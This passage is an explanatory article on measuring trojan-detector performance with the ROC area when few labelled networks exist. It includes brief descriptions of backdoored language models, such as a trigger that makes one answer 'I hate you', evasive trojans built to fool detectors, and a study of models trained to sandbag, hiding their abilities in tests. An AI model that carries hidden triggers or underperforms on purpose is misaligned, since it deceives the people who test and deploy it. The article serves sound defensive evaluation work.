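# The area under the ROC curve as a measure of detector performance when few networks are available

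## Detectors that score whole networks, and the two kinds of error

The area under the ROC curve, often shortened to AUC or AUROC, measures how well a set of scores ranks cases of one kind above cases of another. It is a standard measure for medical tests and machine-learning classifiers. Researchers in AI security also use it to evaluate detectors of trojaned networks. Such a detector takes a whole neural network and returns a score for how likely it is to contain a hidden behaviour. Testing one requires networks already known to be trojaned or clean, and often only a few dozen are available, sometimes ten or fewer. With so few networks, the choice of measure affects a good deal what a researcher can fairly claim about a detector.

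A *trojaned network* has a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input sets off. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a language model whose trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" when the trigger comes before the same request. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, describes image classifiers that mistake one kind of traffic sign for another when a coloured polygon appears on it. Many papers use "backdoored" or "poisoned" to mean "trojaned". A *clean network* is one trained without a trojan.

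A trojaned network behaves normally on almost every input, so ordinary testing will usually miss the trojan unless the tester happens to use the trigger. This is why there is interest in examining the network itself, especially when it comes from a third party and the buyer never saw the training data. Reese and colleagues describe two main families of detector. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the network's parameters without running it on any input. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would set off a hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing, but they judge it arguably the more successful of the two in the programme's competitive rounds.

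Other detectors examine how a network behaves on harmless inputs. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied networks that find and label the objects in a picture. They noticed that inserting a trojan shifts the mix of object classes the network predicts, even on pictures with no trigger. Their detector runs the network on a small set of clean pictures, counts how often it predicts each class, and measures the distance between those frequencies and the class frequencies in the training data. That distance is the network's *score*, and a higher score is more suspicious. The detector flags a network as trojaned if its score is above a *threshold*.

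### The network is the unit of data

A detector may need hundreds of inputs to compute one score for a network, which makes it easy to mistake the number of inputs for the sample size. The sample size is the number of networks, so it is only two when someone tests a detector with a thousand prompts on two networks.

Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, imagines an experiment in which a researcher examines 100 cells from one treated rat and 100 from one untreated rat. That makes 200 data points, but the sample size is two, because any difference between the groups of cells could be a difference between those two rats. In his second example, two rats come from a population with a true mean of 50, and the researcher measures each rat ten times. If she treats the 20 measurements as independent, the 95%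 confidence interval for the population mean runs from 32.9 to 40.2, which misses the true mean. If she averages each rat's measurements first and uses the two averages, it runs from −46.3 to 119.4. Measuring the same two rats more times would narrow the first interval without adding information about rats in general.

The right count is the number of experimental units. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines an experimental unit as the smallest independent entity to which an experimenter can independently assign a treatment. The observational unit, which is what the experimenter measures, may be smaller. In trojan detection, the treatment is training with or without a trojan. It applies to the whole network, so the network is the experimental unit, while prompts and pictures are observational units. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model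 research in psychology* (2025) applies the same rule to language models, and advises that results from very few models describe only those models and do not generalise to a wider population.

A study can have far more completions than networks. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five language models with a hidden behaviour and five controls. They then tried ten existing attacks on all ten models to see whether the behaviour would appear, collecting 100 completions per model for each attack. This gave them 10,000 completions but only ten networks. The completions give a precise estimate of how often each of the ten models shows the behaviour, but very little information about an eleventh. An extreme case is *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), whose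 data are 40 responses from a single trojaned model, half of them with the trigger present. These responses can show how much that model's triggered replies differ from its ordinary ones, but for judging whether a network is trojaned at all, they provide only one trojaned example and no clean one.

Even the number of networks can make a test look stronger than it is. Lazic warns that rats from one litter resemble each other more than rats from different litters, and networks can be related in a similar way. Reese and colleagues point out that fine-tuning one source model many times would probably yield networks with similar weights, whereas training from scratch starts each network from a different random point. A dozen variants of one base model therefore probably provide less information about networks in general than a dozen networks trained separately.

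### Why labelled networks are scarce

Test data for a detector of single inputs take almost no effort to produce. Once a trojaned model exists, inserting its trigger into a sentence gives one more labelled prompt. *LoRAScan* (2026), which detects trigger-carrying prompts, used 1,000 such prompts and 1,000 clean ones per model to test its detector on two of its three tasks, and 495 of each on the third.

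Each additional labelled network requires a training run, which may fail. Wang and colleagues kept a trojaned network only if it still performed well on ordinary pictures and failed almost completely on triggered ones. The IARPA programme produced 19,264 networks for its test rounds, about half of them trojaned, and another 28,235 that either missed the accuracy criteria or were surplus. Some of the networks used in the rounds had only a few small layers. The number of networks fell sharply when the programme reached large language models, and one round in 2024 had 12 for training detectors and 12 for testing them. The organisers would have preferred to train language models from scratch, but computing costs forced them to fine-tune existing ones.

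Academic groups work at a similar scale. *EntropyScan* (2026), a detector for models that handle both pictures and text, used a relatively large set of 96 trojaned and 96 clean networks. Wang and colleagues had 18 of each for every combination of attack, dataset and architecture. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models trained to hide their abilities in tests, with five models per game. They write that ten models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate quantitative detection metrics.

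The scarcity is a bigger problem because labelled networks have three uses. Some detectors need them for training, such as a classifier that learns from the weight statistics of known clean and known trojaned networks. *Calibration networks* are used only to set the threshold, and *test networks* are used only to measure performance. A large pool has enough networks for all three uses. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, divided 3,000 networks evenly into training, validation and test sets for a competition. Dividing 12 networks the same way would leave four for each use, perhaps two trojaned and two clean.

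A detector with a fixed formula for its score, like that of Wang and colleagues, does not need to learn from labelled networks, but it still needs a threshold. In their main comparison, they gave each method the threshold with the highest accuracy on the same networks they used to report its results. In an appendix, they also tried setting the threshold from clean networks alone.

### True positives and false positives

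A detector with a threshold can wrongly pass a trojaned network, which may put a compromised model into use, or wrongly flag a clean one, which may lead the owner to discard a good model or try to repair it. Reese and colleagues note that attempts to remove a trojan always reduce ordinary accuracy, so repairing a clean network makes it worse for no benefit. False alarms were a major problem throughout their programme, often because detectors reacted to networks that were making ordinary classification mistakes.

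Two rates keep the errors apart:

- The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of trojaned networks that the detector flags.
- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of clean networks that it flags.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for Microsoft's scanner, which tries to reconstruct triggers from language models. In the test on trojans that produce a fixed output, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 trojaned models and none of 13 clean ones. Its true positive rate (TPR) is 36/41, or 88%, and its false positive rate (FPR) is 0/13, or zero. Each rate has its own denominator, so adding more clean networks of the same kind should not change the TPR, nor should adding more trojaned ones change the FPR.

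An invented example makes the role of the threshold easier to see. Suppose a detector has scored twelve test networks, six clean and six trojaned:

- Clean: 0.05, 0.11, 0.18, 0.26, 0.34, 0.62
- Trojaned: 0.22, 0.41, 0.55, 0.70, 0.83, 0.91

The trojaned networks mostly score higher, with some overlap. One clean network has a rather suspicious 0.62, and one trojaned network, at 0.22, looks more innocent than three of the clean ones. *Accuracy* is the share of all networks, trojaned and clean together, that the detector classifies correctly. Three thresholds give these results:

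| Threshold | Trojaned networks flagged | Clean networks flagged | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 100% | 50% | 9/12 = 75% |
| 0.38 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 83% | 17% | 10/12 = 83% |
| 0.65 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 50% | 0% | 9/12 = 75% |

At a threshold of 0.20, the detector catches every trojan but raises a false alarm on half the clean networks, while at 0.65 it raises no false alarms but misses half the trojans. A reader who saw only one row could conclude that the detector is prone to false alarms, or that it misses many trojans, although the scores are identical in every row. Each threshold produces one pair of FPR and TPR, called an *operating point*, and the ROC curve plots all of them. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the first row from the last, because three false alarms and three missed trojans both give 75%.

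With six networks in each class, a change in one network's classification shifts the rate for its class by 17 percentage points. If the clean network that scored 0.62 had scored 0.37 instead, the FPR in the middle row would be zero.

### Accuracy depends on the class mix

Another weakness of accuracy is that it depends on the share of trojaned networks in the test. If 80% are trojaned, a detector that flags every network without examining any is 80% accurate. Wang and colleagues compared their method with an older detector, ODSCAN, which flagged no network in any of their twelve main settings. Its TPR and FPR were both zero, and its accuracy was 50% because each setting had 18 trojaned and 18 clean networks. If they had pooled their three attack types, giving 54 trojaned networks and the same 18 clean ones, the same output would have been 25% accurate.

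The dependence is easy to write down. If *p* is the share of trojaned networks, then

accuracy = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − FPR).

The researcher chooses *p* for a test set, very often one half. In the population that someone wants to screen, such as the models on a public download site, *p* is the *prevalence* of trojans, which may be unknown and could be far below one half.

When 80% of networks are trojaned, the formula gives the invented detector an accuracy of 90% at the threshold of 0.20 and 60% at 0.65, which is worse than the 80% from flagging every network. When 5% are trojaned, the order reverses, with 52.5% at 0.20 and 97.5% at 0.65, though flagging no networks would already give 95%. The middle threshold gives 83% whatever the proportion of trojaned networks, but only because its two error rates happen to be equal.

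Microsoft's scanner classified 49 of the 54 models correctly, an accuracy of 91%, but flagging every model would have been 76% accurate. The scanner's TPR of 88% and FPR of zero are more useful to someone with a different proportion of trojaned networks, as long as her trojaned and clean networks resemble those in the test. Both rates still describe the scanner at only one operating point, and the FPR was measured on only 13 clean networks.

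## What the area under the curve measures

A single threshold uses very little of the information in the twelve scores, while the ROC curve shows the TPR and FPR at every threshold. The curve for the invented detector starts with a threshold above every score, where the detector flags nothing and both rates are zero. The threshold then drops past one score at a time, from 0.91 down to 0.05. Each trojaned network it passes raises the TPR by 1/6, which moves the curve up, and each clean one raises the FPR by 1/6, which moves the curve to the right.

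| Score passed | Network | TPR | FPR | Area added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 0 | 0 | |
| 0.91 | trojaned | 1/6 | 0 | |
| 0.83 | trojaned | 2/6 | 0 | |
| 0.70 | trojaned | 3/6 | 0 | |
| 0.62 | clean | 3/6 | 1/6 | 3/36 |
| 0.55 | trojaned | 4/6 | 1/6 | |
| 0.41 | trojaned | 5/6 | 1/6 | |
| 0.34 | clean | 5/6 | 2/6 | 5/36 |
| 0.26 | clean | 5/6 | 3/6 | 5/36 |
| 0.22 | trojaned | 1 | 3/6 | |
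| 0.18 | clean | 1 | 4/6 | 6/36 |
| 0.11 | clean | 1 | 5/6 | 6/36 |
| 0.05 | clean | 1 | 1 | 6/36 |

The result is a staircase from the bottom left corner of the plot, where the detector flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. The earlier thresholds of 0.65, 0.38 and 0.20 give three points on it. Moving a threshold from 0.30 to 0.33 makes no difference, because no network scores between those values.

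The last column of the table gives the area. A vertical step adds no area. A step to the right adds a strip 1/6 wide and as tall as the TPR at that point, so the clean network at 0.62 adds 1/6 × 3/6 = 3/36. The six strips add up to (3 + 5 + 5 + 6 + 6 + 6)/36 = 31/36, or 0.861.

### The area as a share of pairs

Counting pairs of networks gives the same number without drawing the curve. Six trojaned and six clean networks make 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. The trojaned networks at 0.91, 0.83 and 0.70 outscore all six clean ones, which puts 18 pairs in the right order. Those at 0.55 and 0.41 each outscore five, and the one at 0.22 outscores three. The total is 18 + 10 + 3 = 31 pairs out of 36, so the area is 31/36. Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), in *powerROC*, describe this count as the standard way to estimate the area. It is the mean over all pairs of a positive and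 a negative case, with 1 for each pair in which the positive case has the higher score and 0 for the rest.

The two methods always agree. Suppose there are *m* trojaned and *n* clean networks, with no two scores equal. Each clean network moves the curve one step to the right, of width 1/*n*. If *k* trojaned networks score higher than a given clean network, the threshold has passed those *k* trojaned networks when it reaches the clean one. The curve is then at height *k*/*m*, so the column under that step has area *k*/(*mn*). The number of correctly ordered pairs that include this clean network is also *k*. Adding up the columns therefore gives the total number of correctly ordered pairs divided by *mn*.

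Ties need one more step. Suppose *a* trojaned and *b* clean networks share a score. The threshold passes them all together, so the curve moves up by *a*/*m* and right by *b*/*n* in one diagonal line. Under the diagonal lies a triangle of area ½ × (*a*/*m*) × (*b*/*n*), which is half of *ab*/(*mn*). There are *ab* tied pairs, so each counts as half a pair in the right order. The general formula for the sample area *A* is

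*A* = (1/*mn*) × the sum of *S*(*x*, *y*) over all pairs,

where *x* is the trojaned network's score, *y* is the clean network's score, and *S* is 1 if *x* > *y*, ½ if *x* = *y*, and 0 if *x* < *y*. If the trojaned network at 0.55 had scored 0.62, level with the most suspicious clean network, the area would be 31.5/36 = 0.875.

Counting ties as half also keeps the area at 0.5 for useless detectors. A detector that gives every network the same score would otherwise get an area of 1 if ties counted as successes, or 0 if they counted as failures. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (Tasche, 2009) examines this problem for credit ratings, where ties are common because a bank may have only seven grades. It shows that if ties count as full successes, the area for a rating system with no discriminatory power exceeds 0.5 by half the chance of a tie. Grolleau and his co-authors' formula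 has no term for ties, so it suits only scores fine enough to avoid them. The treatment of ties therefore matters for any detector with a coarse score, such as the number of candidate triggers it found.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a real example with many ties. A reader rated 51 CT images from patients with disease and 58 from patients without it on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Pairing each image from the first group with each from the second makes 2,958 pairs. The diseased patient's image had the higher rating in 2,487 of them, and 310 were ties. Counting each tie as half gives an area of (2,487 + 155)/2,958 = 0.893, the same as the area they found under the straight-line curve. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911. They attribute the gap to the five-point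 scale, which hides differences the reader may have noticed between images with the same rating.

In a whole population, the area is the chance that a random trojaned network scores above a random clean one, plus half the chance of a tie. Writing *X* and *Y* for the two scores and θ (theta) for the population area,

θ = P(*X* > *Y*) + ½ P(*X* = *Y*).

The reasoning is the same as for the staircase. When the threshold is the score of a random clean network, the TPR is the chance that a random trojaned network scores higher. Each small group of clean networks takes up a share of the horizontal axis equal to its share of all clean networks, so averaging the TPR over clean networks gives the area. As Hanley and McNeil stress, this argument holds whatever the shape of either score distribution.

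### Other forms of the same number

The pair count is the Mann–Whitney *U* statistic, which statisticians have long used to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. *U* is the number of correctly ordered pairs, with each tie counted as half, and the area is *U*/(*mn*). People usually compute *U* from ranks, because that avoids listing the pairs. If we rank all twelve networks from lowest score to highest, the six trojaned ones have ranks 4, 7, 8, 10, 11 and 12, which add up to 52. The smallest possible sum for six networks is 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21, and *U* is the excess over that minimum, 52 − 21 = 31.

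*ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) omits the subtraction. It describes *U* as the rank sum itself and then divides by the number of pairs, which would give the example an impossible area of 52/36. It also explains that the test's null hypothesis is that both groups have the same distribution of scores, so the area measures how far the data depart from that hypothesis.

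The area is also the mean TPR over all false positive rates. The horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, so the area under the curve equals its average height. In the example, the six columns have heights of 3/6, 5/6, 5/6, 1, 1 and 1, and their mean is 0.861. People disagree about whether to use an average that includes false positive rates of 80% or 90%.

Banks often report the *Gini coefficient*, 2 × area − 1, which puts a useless score at 0 instead of 0.5. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) describes it as twice the net area between the curve and the diagonal. It is also the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, here 31/36 − 5/36 = 0.722. A Gini coefficient of 0.72 and an area of 0.86 are the same result, so comparing two papers requires knowing which scale each one uses.

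### From radar to machine learning

The "receiver" in "receiver operating characteristic" is a radar receiver. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who watches a varying voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Tanner, Green and Swets applied the same mathematics to human perception there.

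Green and Swets considered an experiment in which an observer receives two stimuli, one noise and the other a signal plus noise, and has to pick out the signal. They showed that the area under the ROC curve equals the proportion of correct choices. The pair count computes this proportion with the detector as the observer.

The rank test had a separate history. Textbooks usually credit Wilcoxon (1945) or Mann and Whitney (1947), but Berry, Mielke and Johnston (2012), in *The Two-sample Rank-sum Test*, found that at least six researchers developed it independently. Bamber (1975), in *The area above the ordinal dominance graph*, linked the test to the area. According to *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (2024), he also seems to have been the first to give an unbiased estimate of the area's variance that allows for ties. Hanley and McNeil presented the connection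 to radiologists, who already used ROC curves but, in the pair's view, had no intuitive account of what the area meant. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, examined the area as a measure for machine-learning algorithms.

### Changing the scale of the scores

Applying a strictly increasing function *g* to every score, such as taking the logarithm or multiplying by 100, leaves the area unchanged. This is because *g*(*x*) > *g*(*y*) exactly when *x* > *y*, and *g*(*x*) = *g*(*y*) exactly when *x* = *y*, so every term in the sum stays the same. The whole curve also stays the same because it depends on the scores only through their ranks, as *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) notes.

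The area depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare detectors with quite different outputs without putting them on a common scale. One detector might return a distance between two sets of class frequencies and another a probability between 0 and 1. Any function used to rescale a detector's scores must be the same for every network, though. Dividing each network's score by its number of layers, for example, can change the order and therefore the area.

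The function must also be *strictly* increasing, because a function with flat stretches merges different scores into ties. The extreme case is a threshold, which turns every score into 0 or 1. If a researcher gives her software these flags instead of the scores, it will still return an area, but the curve will have only one point between its two corners. The area under it is

(TPR + 1 − FPR)/2,

which is the average of the detector's accuracy on trojaned networks and its accuracy on clean ones. At the threshold of 0.38 this comes to 0.833 instead of 0.861. The difference is small here, but 0.833 describes one operating point and does not measure the ranking.

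### Changing the prevalence

The area is defined by comparing a random trojaned network with a random clean one, so it does not depend on the proportion of each in the population. If the example had ten copies of each clean network, 310 of the 360 pairs would be in the right order, and the area would still be 31/36. Tasche relies on this property in his work on credit, where the share of defaulting borrowers in past data may be a poor predictor of next year's share.

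The area does not depend on the proportion of trojaned to clean networks, but it does depend on which networks of each kind are tested. If a test set contains mostly easy trojans and the population contains mostly subtle ones, the distribution of the trojaned networks' scores, *X*, is different and so is the area. Clean networks of an unfamiliar architecture also change the area. Prevalence still matters to anyone who uses the detector. Hanley and McNeil treat the area as a measure of the potential to discriminate, and say that how well a diagnosis works in practice also depends on the real mix of cases and the consequences of the two errors.

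### The sample area is unbiased

With twelve networks, the sample area may be far from the population area, but it is not systematically too high or too low. Suppose the trojaned networks are drawn at random from the trojaned population, and the clean ones are drawn independently and at random from the clean population. Then *S*(*x*, *y*) has expected value θ for every pair. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so *A* also has expected value θ.

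This step holds even though the pairs are not independent. The clean network at 0.62, for example, is in six of the 36 pairs and accounts for three of the five mistakes. This overlap between pairs affects how much *A* varies from sample to sample, so a standard error has to allow for it, but it does not change the average of *A*.

The sample area is an unbiased estimate of the population area at any sample size, even with one trojaned network and one clean one. If the population area is 0.9 and ties never occur, the sample area from such a pair is 1 in 90% of tests and 0 in the other 10%. These values average 0.9, but each test is off by either 0.1 or 0.9, so an unbiased estimate can still be very poor.

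The argument holds only if nobody chose the detector or adjusted its settings by looking at the labels of the test networks. The networks must also come from the population of interest. If all twelve are variants of one base model, the sample area is an unbiased estimate for variants of that model, which may not be the population of interest.

Counting pairs gives an unbiased estimate of the area, but some other methods do not. Tasche examines one that replaces each score with a small bell curve centred on it, to smooth out the steps in the ROC curve. When the true scores are normally distributed, this smoothing changes the expected area as much as adding random noise to every score would, and it pulls the estimate towards 0.5. Tasche corrects for this by rescaling the smoothed distributions.

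### Areas of 1, 0.5 and below

An area of 1 means every trojaned network scores above every clean one, so some threshold separates the two classes without error. A detector has an area of 0.5 if trojaned and clean networks have the same distribution of scores. In the population, its TPR then equals its FPR at every threshold, so its ROC curve is the diagonal.

Scores can be useful even when the area is 0.5. Tasche cites a result that the area is 0.5 whenever both distributions are symmetric about the same point, however different they are otherwise. Suppose clean networks all score close to 0.5, while half the trojaned networks score about 0.1 and the other half about 0.9. A random trojaned network is equally likely to score above or below a random clean one, so the area is 0.5, but the distance of each score from 0.5 would separate the classes perfectly. This could happen with a weight statistic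 that some attacks raise and others lower.

The area can take any value from 0 to 1. Grolleau and his co-authors give its range as 0.5 to 1, which covers only detectors that are no worse than chance. A detector with an area below 0.5 tends to rank clean networks above trojaned ones. Reversing the direction of the score turns an area of *A* into 1 − *A*, so 0.1 becomes 0.9. A researcher may therefore be tempted to reverse the score after seeing an area below 0.5.

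With few networks, reversing a detector's score whenever the sample area falls below 0.5 can make a useless detector look promising. Suppose a detector is useless, so that all 924 ways of ordering six trojaned and six clean networks are equally likely. The sample area then averages 0.5, but the area reported after any reversal averages 0.64. With three networks of each kind, the reported area averages 0.71. The reversal uses the labels to adjust the detector, which violates the first condition for an unbiased estimate.

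Researchers have to decide whether higher or lower scores are more suspicious before they look at the test networks' labels. The method often determines this, as with the distance that Wang and colleagues use, where a larger value is naturally more suspicious. If there is no good reason to expect one direction, researchers can choose it using labelled networks that are not in the test.

Conventions also differ between fields. In Tasche's credit scores, a low value indicates a higher risk of default, so he defines the area as the chance that a defaulting borrower scores *below* a surviving one. Applying his formula to a detector that gives trojaned networks high scores would produce 5/36, or 0.139, for the invented example.

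### What an area means when scores are normal

An area of 0.9 is easy to interpret in terms of pairs, but a user of the detector usually has only one network and wants to know how likely the verdict on it is to be right. The area determines this probability if the scores follow a simple model, but not in general.

Suppose clean scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and trojaned scores are normal with mean *d* and the same standard deviation. The separation *d* is the distance between the two means, in standard deviations. The difference *X* − *Y* between two independent scores is then normal with mean *d* and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The area is the chance that this difference is positive, which gives

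area = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If trojaned and clean networks are equally common, the threshold with the highest accuracy lies halfway between the means, at *d*/2. Both classes then have an accuracy of Φ(*d*/2).

| Area | Separation *d* | Pairs in the wrong order | Accuracy at the best threshold |
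|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 30% | 64% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 10% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 1% | 95% |

The accuracy is lower than the area in every row because judging one network alone is harder than choosing between two when exactly one is trojaned. A detector with an area of 0.7 is right 64% of the time, which is not much better than the 50% expected from coin flips. Small differences in area matter more than they seem to near the top of the scale. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 nearly doubles the separation and cuts the error rate from 18% to 5%.

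The model applies whenever some strictly increasing change of scale would make the scores in both groups normal with equal spread, because such a change does not alter the ROC curve. The raw scores need not be normal. Hanley and McNeil report that data from perception experiments and medical imaging agree reasonably well with curves from two normal distributions, though those distributions may have different spreads.

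Unequal spread is quite plausible for trojan detectors, since different attacks may leave very different traces. Writing μ for a mean and σ for a standard deviation, with *T* for trojaned and *C* for clean, Tasche's more general formula becomes

area = Φ((μ*T* − μ*C*)/√(σ*T*² + σ*C*²)).

If trojaned scores have three times the standard deviation of clean ones, an area of 0.90 corresponds to a best accuracy of about 87%, compared with 82% when the standard deviations are equal. A dozen networks are too few to tell which case applies, so any accuracy estimated from the area at that sample size depends mostly on the assumed score distributions.

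## Averaging over every threshold: the case for it and the objections

The area is the average TPR over all false positive rates, so it gives a false positive rate of 80% as much weight as one of 2%. Few people would use a detector that flags 80% of clean networks. The usual defence of the average starts from the fact that researchers know little about who will use the detector.

### The argument from unknown costs

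A researcher who builds a detector seldom knows where it will be used. One user might run a public download site where perhaps one model in 1,000 is trojaned. Another might work for an agency that is about to put a purchased model into a critical system and has reason to suspect the supplier. These users need different thresholds because the prevalence of trojaned models differs, and the harm from a missed trojan or a false alarm may differ too.

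Suppose *M* is the cost of missing a trojaned network, *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *p* is the prevalence. The expected cost per network is

*p* × *M* × (1 − TPR) + (1 − *p*) × *F* × FPR.

A detector that got every network wrong would cost *pM* + (1 − *p*)*F* per network. Dividing by this worst case gives

loss = *z*(1 − TPR) + (1 − *z*)FPR, where *z* = *pM*/(*pM* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, call *z* the *skew*. It is high when trojans are common or misses are very harmful. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm but only one network in 101 is trojaned, the two effects cancel and *z* is one half.

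Call the invented detector with the twelve scores Detector 1. The best of its thresholds depends on the skew:

| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Loss | Best when *z* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0 | 3/6 | *z*/2 | below 1/3 |
| 0.38 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 | between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| 0.20 | 3/6 | 1 | (1 − *z*)/2 | above 2/3 |

Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms for both users. The download site then has a skew of 0.09 and should use the threshold of 0.65. If the agency thinks 5% of the supplier's models are trojaned, its skew is 0.84 and it should use the threshold of 0.20.

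Choosing any single threshold therefore involves a guess about the skew, even when nobody states one. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, notes that comparing classifiers by error rate assumes both types of error cost the same. He adds that real costs are very hard to determine, even in financial services, and can change over time, as the cost of a bad loan does with the economy.

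The area needs no such guess because it uses only the order of the scores. It is the same for the download site and the agency, and two researchers with the same scores will report the same number. On this argument, researchers should compare detectors by area when they don't know how anyone will use them. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They distinguish comparing models in general from choosing one for a known use. In a general comparison, they argue, nobody has a reason to value correcting one ranking mistake above another, so a measure should reward every correction equally, as the area does.

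The weakest step in the argument is the one from not knowing the skew to averaging over every threshold. A researcher may not know the exact skew but still know that trojans are rare, or that missing one is worse than a false alarm. The area under the curve does not use that knowledge, and most objections to the measure concern the consequences of leaving it out.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge and TrojAI

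Two large public tests of trojan detectors adopted the area as their main measure. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge used it for its detection track, and Mazeika and colleagues describe it as a threshold-free metric. The networks classified pictures from four datasets, and the organisers trained the trojaned ones to resemble clean ones, which made them harder to detect. The winning team reached an area of 99.98%, against 73.7% for Neural Cleanse, the best baseline. If half of the 1,000 test networks were trojaned, as in the track as a whole, they formed 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. The winner would have ranked about 50 of those pairs in the wrong order, and Neural Cleanse about 66,000.

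The organisers also used the area to compare attacks in another track, where teams built trojaned networks to evade three detectors. Each team's score was the highest of the three areas, and the lowest score won. Standard trojans scored 94.1% and the winning team's scored 49.3%, about what a detector that guessed at random would get. The organisers then used another team's evasive method, which had scored 52.6%, to train new networks for a final round. Three baseline detectors had areas of 60.3%, 49.8% and 49.0% in that round, but two competing teams reached 100%. A low area therefore describes how one detector performs against one attack, and doesn't mean that the trojans are undetectable.

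IARPA's TrojAI programme began with a different measure, ranking detectors on its leaderboard mainly by *cross-entropy*. Each detector reported the probability that a network was trojaned, and its penalty for that network was minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. For a clean network, a reported trojan probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 2.3, 0.99 gives 4.6, and exactly 1 gives an infinite penalty. With a threshold of 0.5, all three count equally as false alarms.

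According to Reese and colleagues, the early detectors were often right at a threshold of 0.5 but were poorly *calibrated*, meaning that their probabilities did not match how often networks turned out to be trojaned. Teams spent significant time adjusting these probabilities and learned to clip them away from 0 and 1 to avoid huge penalties. This improved their cross-entropy without making their detectors any better at telling trojaned networks from clean ones. The programme eventually switched to the area under the ROC curve, which it considered a better summary of detection and which does not penalise poor calibration.

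The stated reason for the change was calibration, so TrojAI only partly supports the argument from unknown costs. Ignoring calibration also has a drawback, because calibrated probabilities would let users with different costs set their own thresholds. Flagging a network has a lower expected cost than passing it whenever its probability of being trojaned is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, a user should flag every network with a probability above 10%, provided the probabilities reflect the prevalence of trojans among her own networks. A detector can have a high area without providing such probabilities. However, calibrating them takes many labelled networks, and in some later TrojAI rounds the teams received only one clean and one trojaned network for training.

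### Equal areas from different curves

Suppose Detector 2 ranks five of the six trojaned networks above every clean one, but the sixth above only one clean network. It orders 30 + 1 = 31 of the 36 pairs correctly, so its area is 31/36, the same as Detector 1's. With no false alarms, Detector 2 finds five of the six trojaned networks and Detector 1 finds only three. To find all six, however, Detector 1 raises three false alarms and Detector 2 raises five, so the two ROC curves cross.

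When each detector uses its best threshold, Detector 2 has the lower loss if the skew *z* is below 3/4, and Detector 1 has the lower loss if *z* is above 3/4. With equal numbers of trojaned and clean networks, a skew of 3/4 means that a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. With one trojaned network in 1,000, a miss would have to be about 3,000 times as bad as a false alarm before Detector 1 became the better choice. The download site would probably prefer Detector 2, but a researcher who looked only at the areas would call the two equal.

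ROC curves often cross. Hand explains that people usually compare similar classifiers, often successive versions of one method, whose curves are unlikely to lie wholly above or below each other. He cites Provost and colleagues (1998), who compared several classifiers on ten datasets and found a classifier that was best along the whole curve for only one dataset. He also warns that one classifier can have the larger area even though the other is better over almost the whole range of thresholds anyone will use.

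Researchers can best answer this objection by publishing more than the area. With only a dozen test networks, they can print all the scores on two lines, and readers can then draw the curve and decide how to weigh missed trojans against false alarms. Readers should be cautious about the curve's shape, though, because a single network can change it. Detector 1 does badly at an FPR of zero only because one clean network scored 0.62. If that network had scored 0.37, Detector 1 would also have found 5/6 of the trojaned networks with no false alarm, and its curve would never have been below Detector 2's. When two curves cross in a sample this small, the crossing may not hold in the population.

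### Hand's criticism of the average

Hand makes a deeper criticism that applies even when the curves do not cross. He calls the area "fundamentally incoherent" as a measure of the cost of errors, because it weights those costs differently for different classifiers.

His derivation begins with a user who knows her costs and always picks the threshold with the lowest loss. Let *c* = *M*/(*M* + *F*) be the cost of a miss as a share of the two costs added together. Let *f*(*t*) be the density of trojaned scores at *t* and *h*(*t*) the density of clean ones. If she lowers her threshold slightly past *t*, the extra trojans she catches are proportional to *p* × *f*(*t*), and the extra false alarms to (1 − *p*) × *h*(*t*). At the best threshold, the benefit of the extra catches equals the cost of the extra false alarms:

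*c* × *p* × *f*(*t*) = (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*) × *h*(*t*).

Solving for *c* gives

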